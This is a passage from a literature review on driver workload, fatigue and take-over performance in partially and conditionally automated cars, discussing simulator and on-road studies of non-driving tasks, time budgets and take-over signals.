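The Tesla owners had more experience than the novices, but they had also chosen to buy the car and trusted its automation more. A better test of experience follows the same people as they learn. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, lent Level 2 cars to 30 drivers in Utah who had never used such a system. The drivers commuted in them for six to eight weeks. Before and after this period, they did a detection response task on two motorways, in which they responded to a vibration against the forearm.

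In the first session, responses on a straight motorway with heavy traffic took 431 milliseconds in manual driving and 476 with automation, a gap of 45 milliseconds. After the weeks of practice, the gap was 20 milliseconds, mainly because responses with automation had become faster. On a winding mountain motorway, the gap hardly changed, from 48 to 45 milliseconds. Practice seems to have made automation less demanding only where the road was simple. The brain recordings showed no significant difference between manual and automated driving in either session.

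The initially slower responses match the findings of Stapel's team, in a sample almost twice as large. The later improvement is harder to interpret. Drivers may have learned to monitor with less effort, as people do with most skills, or they may have monitored less. Strayer and colleagues favour the second explanation, describing the change as a decrease in the attention drivers paid to driving. Video and vehicle data from the commutes give this some support. The cars issued more warnings as the weeks passed, which suggests that drivers supervised them less closely. Drivers also reported growing more comfortable with letting their minds wander. They took up more non-driving tasks over time, but they did so in manual driving too, so automation may not be the cause.

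On either reading, experiments on novices overstate the workload of regular users. Nearly all the real-vehicle evidence on Level 3 described here comes from single short sessions. A commuter who has used a Level 3 system every day for a year probably finds it less demanding than Figalová's drivers did, and may also find it duller.

### How low demand turns into fatigue

Fatigue can come from too little sleep or from the task itself. In *How to Counteract Driver Fatigue during Conditional Automated Driving*, Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues (2024) divide task-related fatigue into active fatigue, which comes from a heavy load such as dense traffic or poor visibility, and passive fatigue, which comes from monotonous, undemanding tasks. They expect Level 3 driving to cause mainly passive fatigue because the driver no longer steers and is given no other task instead.

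When demand is low, a driver who notices that they are becoming drowsy may work to stay awake, by sitting up or forcing themselves to look around. Stapel and colleagues explain that this raises workload even though the task is no harder. The relation between demand and workload is therefore U-shaped. A driver can find an uneventful hour hard work, and a high questionnaire score would not show whether the driver had been busy or struggling to stay awake.

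The duration of automated driving matters as well as its monotony. In a simulator experiment that Loew and colleagues describe, Bourrelly and colleagues had 30 drivers complete automated phases of 10, 60 and 10 minutes, in that order, each ending with a take-over. After the long phase, drivers were more fatigued than after either short phase, took longer to get their hands and feet back to the controls, and swerved more sharply to avoid an obstacle. Fatigue did not differ significantly between the two short phases, even though the second came after more than an hour in the simulator. Fatigue seems to have built up during unbroken automation, and a spell of manual control seems to have reversed much of it. The drivers watched a film they had chosen throughout, so entertainment alone did not prevent these effects.

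This may help explain why the real-vehicle results on fatigue differ. Stapel's drivers had automated phases of about ten minutes and reported no extra sleepiness. Strayer's commuters, who had to keep supervising and could switch the system off at any time, showed no more fatigue on video with automation than without it. Figalová's drivers had no duties for 17 minutes and reported more sleepiness than in manual driving. The studies' methods differ too much to tell how much of the contrast comes from the length of the ride and how much from the level of automation.

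Loew and colleagues report that, in an experiment with 48 people, those who monitored an automated car showed more signs of fatigue than those who read or watched a video. Monitoring is therefore a poor remedy for fatigue. It uses capacity while the driver is alert, and over time it makes the driver less alert. Level 3 drivers can avoid both effects, but only if they have something else to do.

### Countermeasures

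Loew and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of ways to reduce fatigue in Level 3 driving. Ten of them tested non-driving tasks. The following table summarises six of these.

| Activity | Drivers | Minutes | Effect on fatigue | Effect on taking over or driving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a voice assistant | 24 | 30 | Lower; nobody nodded off, against six drivers without it | No difference in mean take-over time |
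| Quiz on a touch screen | 73 | 30 | No increase, unlike with a dull letter-spotting task | No difference |
| Tetris | 40 | 60 | Lower than with no activity | No difference |
| Activities of the driver's choice | 42 | 60 | Some drivers still reached a questionable level | Little difference |
| Reading or watching a video | 48 | 8.5 | Lower than when monitoring | No difference in reaction time |
| Phone conversation | 160 | 4.5 | No effect on engagement with the task | Steadier position in the lane |

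Games and quizzes have the most consistent results. They require regular responses, whereas a driver can doze off during a film. The comparison between Tetris and freely chosen activities also supports this, although the researchers lost some of the eye-closure data in the free-choice experiment. In practice, drivers will choose their own activities, and many will choose a film.

Loew and colleagues are more positive about this evidence than their own summaries justify. They write that every study found its countermeasure effective, yet the phone conversation in the table did not reduce fatigue. They also conclude from another experiment that combining a film with prompts to check the road can help prevent fatigue, but by their own description, the participants who watched films were more fatigued than those who monitored. The studies measured fatigue in too many different ways for a meta-analysis,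 and the activities lasted from 4.5 minutes to an hour.

Less fatigue rarely led to faster take-overs. The drivers may not have been tired enough for it to matter, or the need to disengage from a game may have offset the benefit of being awake. The voice assistant kept drivers awake, and they got their hands and feet to the controls sooner, but it also increased their cognitive workload. A measure that counters underload will nearly always add some load, so the designer has to make sure that the driver can disengage quickly.

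Loew and colleagues recommend starting an activity once the driver shows signs of fatigue and continuing it for as long as possible. They argue that drivers would find this less annoying than an activity imposed from the outset. Only one of the 12 studies, a quiz experiment with 16 drivers, waited for a set level of drowsiness before starting the activity. The car could also adapt its driving, for example by slowing down, moving to the slow lane or making no further lane changes. After a test drive, 31 people rated these three options highest among the measures the car could take, but none of the studies under review measured their effect on fatigue.

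One of the 12 was a real-world driving study with 71 participants. Listening to relaxation music made them significantly sleepier. The researchers then had them either type words or exercise with a small fitness device, and nobody in either group went beyond step 7 of the nine-step sleepiness scale, which describes someone who is sleepy but not struggling to stay awake. Each activity lasted only eight and a half minutes, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through a long motorway journey.

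## Simulator experiments on non-driving tasks

A non-driving task affects a Level 3 driver's workload both while the driver is doing it and when the driver has to drop it for a take-over. The two effects can differ in size. Eating hot soup takes little thought but is awkward to interrupt, whereas a driver can abandon a difficult sum without any physical movement. Simulators suit this question because researchers can stage the same emergency after every task without endangering anyone.

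### What a task occupies

Researchers often describe a task by how much it occupies the eyes, ears, hands and mind. A film, for instance, occupies the eyes, the ears and, if it is interesting, the mind. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, uses this scheme.

A take-over has several parts, and a task may delay one without delaying the others. *Modeling takeover time based on non-driving-related task attributes in highly automated driving* separates motor reactions, such as getting the hands to the wheel, from mental ones. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, describe the mental part with a theory of task switching from laboratory psychology. In this theory, any task involves identifying what is there, choosing a response and making a movement, and switching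 tasks also requires adopting the new goal and recalling its rules. Some of this can start before the take-over request. A driver listening to music can look at the traffic and may already know what is ahead when the request comes, while a driver playing Tetris has to work it out from the start.

Shi and Bengler also consider an opposite effect. People respond more slowly when a signal reaches them through a different sense from the one they have just been using, so switching to driving may be easier from a task that resembles it. Shi and Bengler judged resemblance by the mental functions each activity uses, such as visual processing, spatial processing and memory for speech. By this standard, Tetris resembles driving more closely than music does, so this effect would make drivers take over sooner after Tetris than after music.

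### Five activities and three rankings

*Effects of non-driving related tasks on mental workload and take-over times* (Müller, Fernandes-Estrela and colleagues, 2021) compared five activities in a simulator in Darmstadt. The 56 participants read a text, listened to a radio report, watched a science programme, texted with the experimenter about subjects such as food and holidays, and monitored the ride with no other task. Each activity had its own urban drive of about 19 minutes. The tasks ran on a tablet on the centre console, so nobody had to hold a device. Participants earned more if they could answer at least half of the questions about the content.

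In one part of each drive, Müller's team recorded heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as workload rises. Participants then filled in the weighted NASA-TLX. In another part, they did a detection response task with the light attached to the head so it stayed in view wherever they looked. The bottom row of the table gives measurements taken beforehand in the paused simulator, with no task.

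| Activity | NASA-TLX | Heart rate variability (ms) | Response to light (ms) | Take-over time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 52 | 39 | 455 | 1.64 |
| Listening | 51 | 39 | 347 | 1.10 |
| Watching | 49 | 40 | 362 | 1.48 |
| Texting | 46 | 34 | 537 | 1.49 |
| Monitoring | 42 | 39 | 336 | 1.11 |
| At rest | 23 | 46 | 268 | – |

Texting was the least demanding of the four tasks on the questionnaire but the most demanding on the other two measures. The questionnaire ranking is weak because the only significant difference was between reading and monitoring. Still, it provides no evidence that texting was harder than the other tasks.

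Müller and colleagues suggest that participants rated texting as easy because they enjoyed it. They gave it low frustration ratings, and the NASA-TLX counts frustration as part of workload, so an enjoyable task scores lower than a dull one that takes the same mental effort. But the other two measures may exaggerate the load of texting. Typing moves the arm, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that physical effort also reduces heart rate variability. Participants responded to the light by pressing a button on the door's armrest, so texting and responding both required hand movements. Multiple resource theory predicts that these would interfere even if the driver had plenty of mental capacity left. Texting may still have been the most demanding activity, but this interference probably accounts for some of the 200-millisecond gap between texting and monitoring.

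Reading scored high on the questionnaire and the detection response task. Müller and colleagues write that reading was also one of the most demanding tasks according to the heart measurements, but their figures don't support this, since heart rate variability was the same for reading as for monitoring.

Monitoring was also more demanding than sitting in the paused simulator. Participants rated it 19 points higher and responded to the light 69 milliseconds more slowly. Monitoring meant supervising the car as a Level 2 driver would, so the experiment compares four tasks with supervision and has no condition in which a Level 3 driver does nothing.

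### Take-over times after the five activities

Once in each drive, the car approached an obstacle on a straight road at 50 km/h. It issued a take-over request with a six-second time budget, using sound, seat vibration and a symbol projected onto the road. Müller's team measured the time until the driver first braked or steered.

Participants took about 1.5 or 1.6 seconds to take over after the three activities that drew their eyes to the tablet, and 1.1 seconds after the two that didn't. They responded to the light at nearly the same speed while listening and while watching, which suggests similar mental loads, yet they took almost 0.4 seconds longer to take over after watching. They responded to the light much more slowly while texting than while watching, but their take-over times were practically equal. Take-over time seems to have depended more on where the driver had been looking than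 on how much mental capacity the task used.

Müller and colleagues concluded that high workload delays the take-over, because participants who responded more slowly to the light also tended to take over more slowly. The relationship accounts for about 10% of the variation in take-over times. The analysis appears to treat about 270 drives as independent, although each participant contributed up to five, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Reading and texting occupy the eyes and slow the response to the light, so the correlation could arise even if workload had no effect of its own.

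The averages may also hide some slow drivers. Müller and colleagues report that the slowest tenth of drivers took at least 3.42 seconds after texting, which matters more for safety than the average of 1.49 seconds. But they also report a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds for the same condition, and with that many slow drivers it would have to be above 0.6 seconds. Either the 3.42 or the 0.28 must be wrong or refer to a different measure.

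Müller and colleagues ask whether Level 3 is worth pursuing, or whether cars should permit non-driving tasks only at Level 4, where nobody has to take over. Their results seem too mild to justify that restriction. The slowest activity used about half a second more of the time budget than monitoring did, and nobody hit the obstacle. However, the researchers had removed all other traffic, and participants knew they were in a simulator. When asked whether they would have behaved differently in real traffic, participants answered 3.5 on average, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

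### Hands, eyes and resemblance to driving

Shi and Bengler's meta-analysis, which covers only Level 3 driving in passenger cars, compares task features more directly. The last column of the table gives their standardized effect sizes in seconds, assuming a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds.

| Comparison | Studies | Effect size | Approximate delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active task against monitoring | 12 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
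| Task the driver must put away against one that leaves the hands free | 11 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Visual task against non-visual task | 9 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Task less similar to driving against task more similar | 22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

All four effects were statistically significant, but the last is too small to matter much. Its small size also suggests a provisional answer to the question about Tetris and music. Any advantage Tetris has from resembling driving should be smaller than the disadvantage of occupying the eyes, and music occupies neither the eyes nor the hands.

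Shi and Bengler estimated each effect separately, so the four effects can't simply be added together. People holding a phone are usually also looking at it, so part of the delay attributed to the hands may come from looking away. Müller's experiment suggests that the eyes have an effect of their own, because its participants held nothing. The 2024 meta-analysis supports a separate effect of the hands, because tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened take-over time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it more.

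The clearest way to separate these features is to keep the content of a task the same and change how the driver performs it. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Petermann-Stock and colleagues that did roughly this with a quiz. Drivers always heard the question, but the answer options were either spoken or shown on a screen, and drivers replied either aloud or by hand. Take-over performance was worst in the version that combined listening, thinking, looking and using the hands. This suggests that car makers could make a task interfere less with take-overs without banning it, for example by reading messages aloud and accepting spoken replies. Shi and Bengler suggest providing a place where drivers can quickly put down a book or a drink, and designing in-car functions so that drivers don't need to pick up a device.

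Two experiments found no difference between tasks in how quickly drivers reached for the wheel. In one, cited by Müller and colleagues, drivers had been writing emails, reading news or watching videos. In the other, reported in *Non-driving-related tasks, workload, and takeover performance in highly automated driving contexts*, Yoon and Ji (2019) did find differences between tasks in where drivers looked and how well they took over. A loud signal may get drivers' hands to the wheel quickly whether or not they know what to do next. If so, studies that measure only the time to first touch would miss most of the effect.

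Yoon and Ji also found that rated workload differed significantly between tasks, but that its correlation with take-over performance depended on the task. The correlation was positive for drivers who had used an entertainment console and mostly negative for those who had watched a video or used a smartphone. If the same workload score can go with a better take-over after one task and a worse one after another, designers can't use the score alone to decide which tasks to allow.

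### Memory, arithmetic and directions

In most of these comparisons, tasks differ in how they occupy the eyes and hands. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, compared different kinds of thinking instead. Their 42 drivers rode along a simulated motorway at up to 110 km/h and took over 21 times, with ten seconds' notice. They had to leave at an exit, steer around an accident or slow down for fog. Before each take-over they did one of the following:

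- a memory task known as the n-back, in which they heard or saw a series of items and recalled the latest one or the one presented one or two places earlier
- a calculation task, counting backwards aloud from 3,000 in steps of three or five
- a spatial task, in which they listened to a description of a route and worked out which way a person would be facing at the end
- no task

Drivers differ in how hard they find arithmetic, so Wang's team measured load by each driver's own NASA-TLX rating, on a scale from 1 to 21. They examined which results changed with this rating and which depended on the kind of task. In the table, a fixation is a pause of the gaze on one point, and a saccade is the jump to the next.

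| Pattern | Taking over | Heart, skin and breathing | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with load, whatever the task | Lower speed, less lateral acceleration | Smaller differences between successive heartbeats, higher skin conductance, less regular breathing | More fixations and saccades, smaller saccade angles |
| Changed with load, but by an amount that depended on the task | Take-over time | Balance of slow and fast heart rhythms, depth of breathing | None |
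| Depended on the task but not on load | None | None | Pupil area |
| No significant change | Steering angle, lane position, longitudinal acceleration | Heart rate, breathing rate, several others | Share of time in fixations or saccades |

Drivers generally took over later when their load was higher. Wang and colleagues compared how steeply take-over time rose with load from each task. The rise was steeper for arithmetic than for the memory task, by what appears to be 0.07 seconds per point on the load scale. Five extra points of load would then delay the take-over by 0.35 seconds more with arithmetic than with the memory task. In their discussion, however, they treat 0.07 seconds as the total extra delay that a calculation task would cause. They conclude that in-car systems should avoid making drivers calculate, for instance to work out whether an electric car will reach its destination.

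The kind of task made no significant difference once the driver had taken over. Speed fell by 0.21 metres per second for each point of load, which Wang and colleagues interpret as drivers compensating for having less spare capacity. Slowing down was also the correct response to the fog and the exit, so the lower speeds are not evidence of worse driving. Other work suggests that cognitive tasks can impair control of the car. Lee, Yoon and Ji (2021), in *Effects of Non-Driving-Related Task Attributes on Takeover Quality in Automated Vehicles*, gave drivers one of nine tasks. Wang and colleagues report that the cognitive ones, such as talking with passengers, were associated with poorer control of both speed and lane position. They also cite a finding by Xu and colleagues that the effects of cognitive load can last up to five minutes after a take-over.

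Some of the results are less certain than they look in the table. Drivers rated their load after each take-over, so those who had just struggled to avoid an accident may have given higher ratings for that reason. The slow take-over would then have raised the rating, rather than high load slowing the take-over. This could also explain why load ratings varied among drivers who had no task. Wang's team also tested 24 outcomes for effects of load, of task and of the two combined. About three or four of these 72 tests would be expected to be significant by chance. Sixteen were, so the overall pattern is probably real, but some of the weaker results, such as those for skin conductance and the differences between heartbeats, may be due to chance.

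The tasks are also artificial. Tasks like the n-back are easy to control but may not reflect what drivers choose to do, which *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* gives as a reason for caution about much of the field. Someone counting backwards for a bonus, for example, is under more pressure to continue than someone reading for pleasure, who can look up at the end of a paragraph.

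### Whether a moderate task is better than none

Non-driving tasks look harmful in most of the comparisons so far, but these usually compare doing a task with monitoring while still alert. According to malleable attentional resources theory, an idle driver's attentional capacity may shrink, and a moderate task may prevent that. Testing this requires comparing a task with no task over a drive long enough for boredom to set in.

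Coyne and colleagues pooled 32 studies of Level 3 driving and found that non-driving tasks increased heart rate and the skin's electrical activity and reduced heart rate variability. Evidence for specific effects of visual or manual tasks was mixed. Wang and colleagues found no effect on heart rate and attributed this to heart rate responding more to workload when people drive manually. The pooled result casts doubt on that explanation, because heart rate evidently does respond in Level 3 driving, at least when a task is compared with no task.

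These changes show arousal, which could mean that the driver is under strain or just awake. The 2023 meta-analysis presents tasks as a threat to situation awareness and attention. Coyne (2025) includes the meta-analysis in a doctoral thesis, *Merging psychology and technology*, but takes the same results as support for using tasks to raise drivers' physiological activity. Both interpretations could be right, since a task may make the same driver more alert and less aware of the road.

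Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, found more fatigue after 50 minutes of automated driving with no task than during manual driving or automated driving with an n-back task. Almost half of the drivers had to make an effort to stay awake. If the two automated drives differed in length, that could explain part of the difference in fatigue between them.

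Kusch and Frank (2023) ran a fuller simulator experiment, described in *Aufgabeneinflüsse auf die Übernahme aus hochautomatisierter Fahrt*, a German report on driving for work. The 69 participants imagined that they worked for a catering company. Each made three motorway trips of about 40 minutes at 60 km/h, two while planning delivery routes on a screen and one with no task. After 28 or 35 minutes, the car signalled them to take over and the route planner disappeared from the screen.

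Without a task, drivers became steadily sleepier. Route planning kept sleepiness down throughout, though average sleepiness stayed below step 7 of the Karolinska scale in both conditions. Drivers rated the trips with route planning as fairly strenuous, and this rating did not rise after the take-over. Trips without a task felt easier before the take-over, but their effort rating rose after it. Kusch and Frank suspect that the rating with route planning was already too high to rise much further. If so, the lack of a rise doesn't show that taking over was easier after route planning.

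Take-over times did not differ significantly, averaging 2.51 seconds with route planning and 2.41 without. However, drivers took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel, which they could do without understanding the traffic. Those who had been planning routes were slightly less likely to remember the speed limit. Kusch and Frank conclude that these drivers reacted promptly but with an incomplete picture of the situation. Each take-over led to a second hazard, which should have shown whether this affected their driving, but the hazards unfolded too differently from one driver to the next to compare.

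The task made a much larger difference when the car gave no warning. In an earlier study on a test track, 19 people used a version of the route planner during automated driving and 18 had no task. When a sound signalled them to take over within ten seconds, both groups managed in time. When drivers had to notice a gradual visual change for themselves, the task increased the risk of a late take-over by 150%. Some drivers didn't react because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. This matters because, as Kusch and Frank point out, German law requires drivers to resume control when necessary even without a request.

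Drivers on the test track rated their workload on a scale from 0 (underload) to 200 (overload), with 100 as the ideal. The average was 118 with the route planner and 81 without it, about equally far from the ideal. A lighter task might have brought the average closer to 100, as the argument for moderate tasks would predict, but the researchers did not test one. They note that the scale has no norms to show whether a score of 81 or 118 is a cause for concern.

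Kusch and Frank's team also pooled nine simulator studies with 463 participants and found that non-driving tasks made take-overs more dangerous on average. The tasks reduced the smallest time to collision, which is the time left before a crash if nobody changed speed or direction, by about 1.1 seconds. The standardized effect was 0.33 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.63), so the true effect could be anything from negligible to fairly large. There were too few studies to show which kinds of task were responsible.

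However, drivers do not always take over better after monitoring. Wang and colleagues describe a simulator study by Liu and colleagues in which drivers performed better after texting or conversing than after monitoring, and worst after an error-detection task. This fits the argument for moderate tasks but conflicts with the average delay Shi and Bengler found for active tasks.

The case for a moderate task therefore depends on the warning the car gives. A task that leaves the hands free can keep the driver awake without slowing the take-over much if the system reliably warns the driver ten seconds in advance, but the same task is a serious risk if the driver may have to spot a problem unaided. The length of the drive probably matters too, since an alert driver on a ten-minute trip doesn't need a task to prevent underload.

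Kusch and Frank turned their findings into a traffic-light scheme for employers, which assumes that the car gives ten seconds' warning. Tasks that require holding something are red, and so are visually demanding tasks that prevent the driver from watching the road. Mentally demanding tasks are amber because the evidence on them is less clear. No task is green. Kusch and Frank explain that failing to find a significant delay doesn't prove that a task is safe, especially in a small experiment. To prove that a task is safe, researchers would have to decide beforehand how much delay is acceptable, perhaps 0.3 seconds, and then show that the true delay is smaller.

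## Simulator experiments on take-over requests

Even when designers can't control what a driver is doing, they can choose how early a take-over request comes, whether the driver hears, sees or feels it, and how much information it gives. These choices may affect workload in the few seconds after the request, when overload is most likely. Researchers have tested all of these choices in simulators, but they have measured workload far less often than how quickly and how well drivers take over.

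### A take-over second by second

A driver who gets a take-over request has to notice the signal, stop any other task (such as writing an email), assess the traffic situation, choose an action and stabilize the car. These steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard.

Noticing a loud take-over signal takes little effort, but putting aside a task such as email takes longer, especially when the driver is holding a phone. Drivers' hands reach the wheel after about two seconds on average, according to Yan, Pichen and colleagues (2024) in *Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction*, a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. Steering or braking usually starts soon afterwards. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) cite an average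 take-over time of 2.72 seconds across 520 earlier results, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Ideally, the driver has understood the scene by then, but Liang and colleagues point out that a driver with too little time may have to act before understanding it.

In *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the pupil size of 37 young drivers to find out where workload rises in this sequence, because pupils widen with mental effort. They scaled each driver's measurements from 0 (narrowest) to 1 (widest).

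| Stage | Mean pupil width |
|---|---|
| Last 3 seconds before the request | 0.491 |
| From the request to the take-over | 0.513 |
| From the take-over to passing the hazard | 0.520 |
| First 3 seconds after passing the hazard | 0.529 |

Drivers' pupils widened most between the first two stages, when drivers noticed the signal, dropped their task and began to read the scene. They kept widening even after the drivers had passed the hazard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control of the car before they have fully recovered mentally. However, the changes are small compared with the variation between measurements. Zhang and colleagues ruled out light as a cause because the room's lighting was constant, but a driver who looks up from a phone to a large screen may still see a change in brightness.

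Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, examined the same period second by second. Each of their 102 students interrupted a memory task on a tablet eight times to take over driving, with either four or seven seconds' notice, and responded after 2.3 seconds on average. With the shorter notice, they blinked less between two and four seconds, which Du and colleagues interpret as a sign of taking in a lot of information quickly. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, peaked at five seconds. Heart rate rose more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic, but this difference appeared only after about 12 seconds.

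Sweating and heart rate lag behind whatever causes them, so a peak in skin conductance at five seconds probably reflects something that happened earlier. Blinking responds faster, which makes it the best of the three measures for timing workload. It suggests that workload peaks about two to four seconds after the request, when the driver is reading the scene and starting to act.

### Time budget

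Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a longer time budget reduces workload. Their drivers took over 16 times, once for each combination of four activities, two time budgets (three and seven seconds) and two situations. After each take-over, they filled in a version of the NASA-TLX with ten-step scales.

The average rating was 4.00 with a three-second time budget and 3.71 with a seven-second one, a difference equivalent to about three points on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), but it may be real, because ratings were lower with the longer budget after all four activities and in both situations. The statistical test also did not account for the same drivers rating both budgets, and one that did might have found a clear difference. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference, since the short and long budgets came equally late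 in the published sequence on average.

Pupil size showed the opposite pattern, with wider pupils under the seven-second budget, particularly after the take-over. Wider pupils normally indicate higher workload. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with more time used it to study the road. But if pupils widen gradually after a request, they will be wider late in a seven-second take-over simply because more time has passed. The pupil result is therefore weak evidence that a longer budget makes a take-over harder.

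In Du's experiment, skin conductance was higher with four seconds' notice than with seven, from about the fifth second to the tenth, but the length of notice accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Drivers with higher skin conductance also tended to have more negative facial expressions, so Du and colleagues conclude that the shorter notice caused more stress. Stress and mental effort can both raise skin conductance, and the researchers did not ask drivers to rate their workload.

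Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, compared time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds in a simulator experiment with 37 people. A countdown showed the time left, and there was no hazard ahead. The time budget affected the six NASA-TLX ratings when the team analysed them together, but it had no significant effect on a workload estimate based on brain activity. That estimate also showed no difference between town and country roads or between non-driving tasks, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect differences in workload.

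These experiments suggest that very short time budgets make take-overs somewhat more demanding, but they do not show which budget is best. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on take-overs and found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments. The recommendations differ partly because researchers judge budgets by different standards. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, while researchers in another considered 10 seconds enough for a safe and efficient take-over.

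The right time budget also depends on speed. In seven seconds, a car travels about 156 metres at 80 km/h and 253 metres at 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues cite a study that found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. They argue that cars should adapt the budget to the driver and the situation, aiming to leave a small margin after the driver has taken over. A driver who needs three seconds of a seven-second budget has a margin of four seconds. Because a minority of drivers take much longer than average, a budget based on the average would leave some of them with no margin.

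Liang and colleagues warn that an excessively long time budget can reduce alertness and make the take-over less efficient. A driver who looks up 30 seconds early may see an empty road, decide that the request was a false alarm and go back to reading email. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, a Level 3 experiment, used a five-second budget partly because earlier research suggested that this was long enough without encouraging drivers to rely too much on the automation. It measured how long drivers took to press a button, so it does not show how the budget affected workload. The warning about alertness is plausible, but the evidence for it comes more from drivers' responses than from direct measurements of underload.

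### Why a fast take-over can be a demanding one

Drivers often take over faster when they have less time. Liang and colleagues list mean take-over times for six experiments that compared several time budgets, and in four of them drivers were clearly slower with longer budgets. In one of the four, the mean was 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget and 2.98 seconds with a seven-second budget. A faster take-over does not necessarily mean a lower workload. Zhang's drivers rated the three-second budget as slightly harder, and Du's drivers showed more signs of stress with a four-second budget.

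Take-over time is a poor guide to workload because a driver under pressure may act before thinking. One driver might grab the wheel after 1.5 seconds and swerve without checking the next lane, while another might take four seconds, look in the mirror and change lanes smoothly. The first is faster but probably under more strain. The time drivers take to get physically ready is an even poorer guide, since Liang and colleagues note that it varies little between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex.

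### Urgency and the type of hazard

The situation behind the request affects workload too. Zhang's drivers had to avoid a crash ahead in half of their take-overs. In the other half, the lane markings disappeared and they only had to stay in lane. They rated the crash take-overs as more demanding (4.08 against 3.63), a significant difference. Their pupils were also slightly wider in the crash take-overs, but not significantly so.

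Yan and colleagues compared hazards in a meta-analysis of 38 papers. They called a situation static if something stationary caused the take-over request, such as roadworks or a broken-down car, and dynamic if the cause was moving, such as a car braking suddenly ahead. All the differences below were statistically significant.

| Measure | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Take-over time (s) | 2.49 | 2.32 |
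| Time to brake (s) | 3.70 | 3.18 |
| Time to steer (s) | 3.24 | 4.59 |
| Maximum acceleration or braking (m/s²) | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Smallest time to collision (s) | 3.29 | 2.39 |
| NASA-TLX | 39.2 | 29.7 |

In dynamic situations, drivers braked harder and came closer to a collision, yet they reported lower workload. Yan and colleagues expected the opposite, and they suggest that differences in the non-driving tasks may be responsible.

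Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of hazard require different actions. Drivers braked sooner in dynamic situations and steered sooner in static ones. Braking for a slowing car is a fairly simple decision, but steering around a stationary one means checking the mirrors and finding a gap. The static situations may therefore have involved more mental work, even though drivers had more time.

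However, this comparison is mostly between different experiments, which also differed in their time budgets, tasks and drivers. Yan and colleagues analysed any measure with at least four studies, including at least one of each type of situation, so the workload result may rest on far fewer than 38 papers. The workload result also doesn't contradict Zhang's. Yan and colleagues grouped faded lane markings with obstacles, so they would have classified both of Zhang's situations as static.

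### Sound, sight and touch

Under multiple resource theory, an audible take-over request should work better than a visual one for a driver who is reading. Yoon, Kim and Ji tested each type of signal separately and in combination. The table gives their mean take-over times in seconds, as reported by Liang and colleagues.

| Signal | After a phone conversation | After watching a video |
|---|---|---|
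| Sight | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Touch | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Sight and touch | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Sound and touch | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Sight and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Drivers took over faster with any combination of signals than with any single signal, but no faster with all three than with two. The differences are modest, given that individual take-over times had a standard deviation of about one second. A combined signal might reduce workload by making the request easier to notice, or increase it by startling the driver, but take-over times alone don't show which.

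The position of a visual signal did affect some workload ratings in another experiment by Gomaa's team. The 29 participants saw the request either in their line of sight on the simulated windscreen or on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. They had seven seconds before a collision and rated their workload after each take-over. They missed 15 requests on the tablet and 3 on the windscreen, of about 116 requests in each position.

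Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly, but drivers reported less physical demand, time pressure and frustration with the windscreen display and gave higher ratings on the performance scale. If a high rating meant good performance and Gomaa's team added it to the total without reversing it, it would have partly offset the lower ratings on the other three scales. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that the position of the signal makes no difference to workload.

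A car could also choose the signal to suit what the driver is doing. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022) describes a system that vibrates if the driver is watching a film and uses a visual warning if the driver is talking to a passenger. The experiment compared this system with one that always used sound. Matching the signal to the activity follows the logic of multiple resource theory, but a driver who is looking at the passenger could miss a visual warning.

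### What the request tells the driver

A general alarm leaves the driver to find the problem and decide what to do. A more informative signal could give the driver some of this information in advance, for example that they need to change lanes. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*. In a laboratory, 45 people watched videos of a car driving itself and responded to each request by pressing one of two buttons, to change either lane or speed. Some signals showed in advance whether the task would involve lane or speed, while others showed only that one of the two was coming.

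Participants responded in 585 milliseconds on average after an informative signal and 628 after a general one. In half of the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. This task stood in for a distraction such as a phone ringing just after the request. The informative signal still helped in these trials, but its advantage fell from 50 to 37 milliseconds. Berger and colleagues recommend that cars give informative requests and block incoming calls during a take-over.

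The experiment measured only response times and errors, so it does not establish that informative signals reduce workload. Participants took 31 milliseconds longer over the word task after an informative signal, presumably because they were already preparing for the lane or speed change. This suggests that informative signals may shift workload earlier, with preparation using some capacity at first and saving time later.

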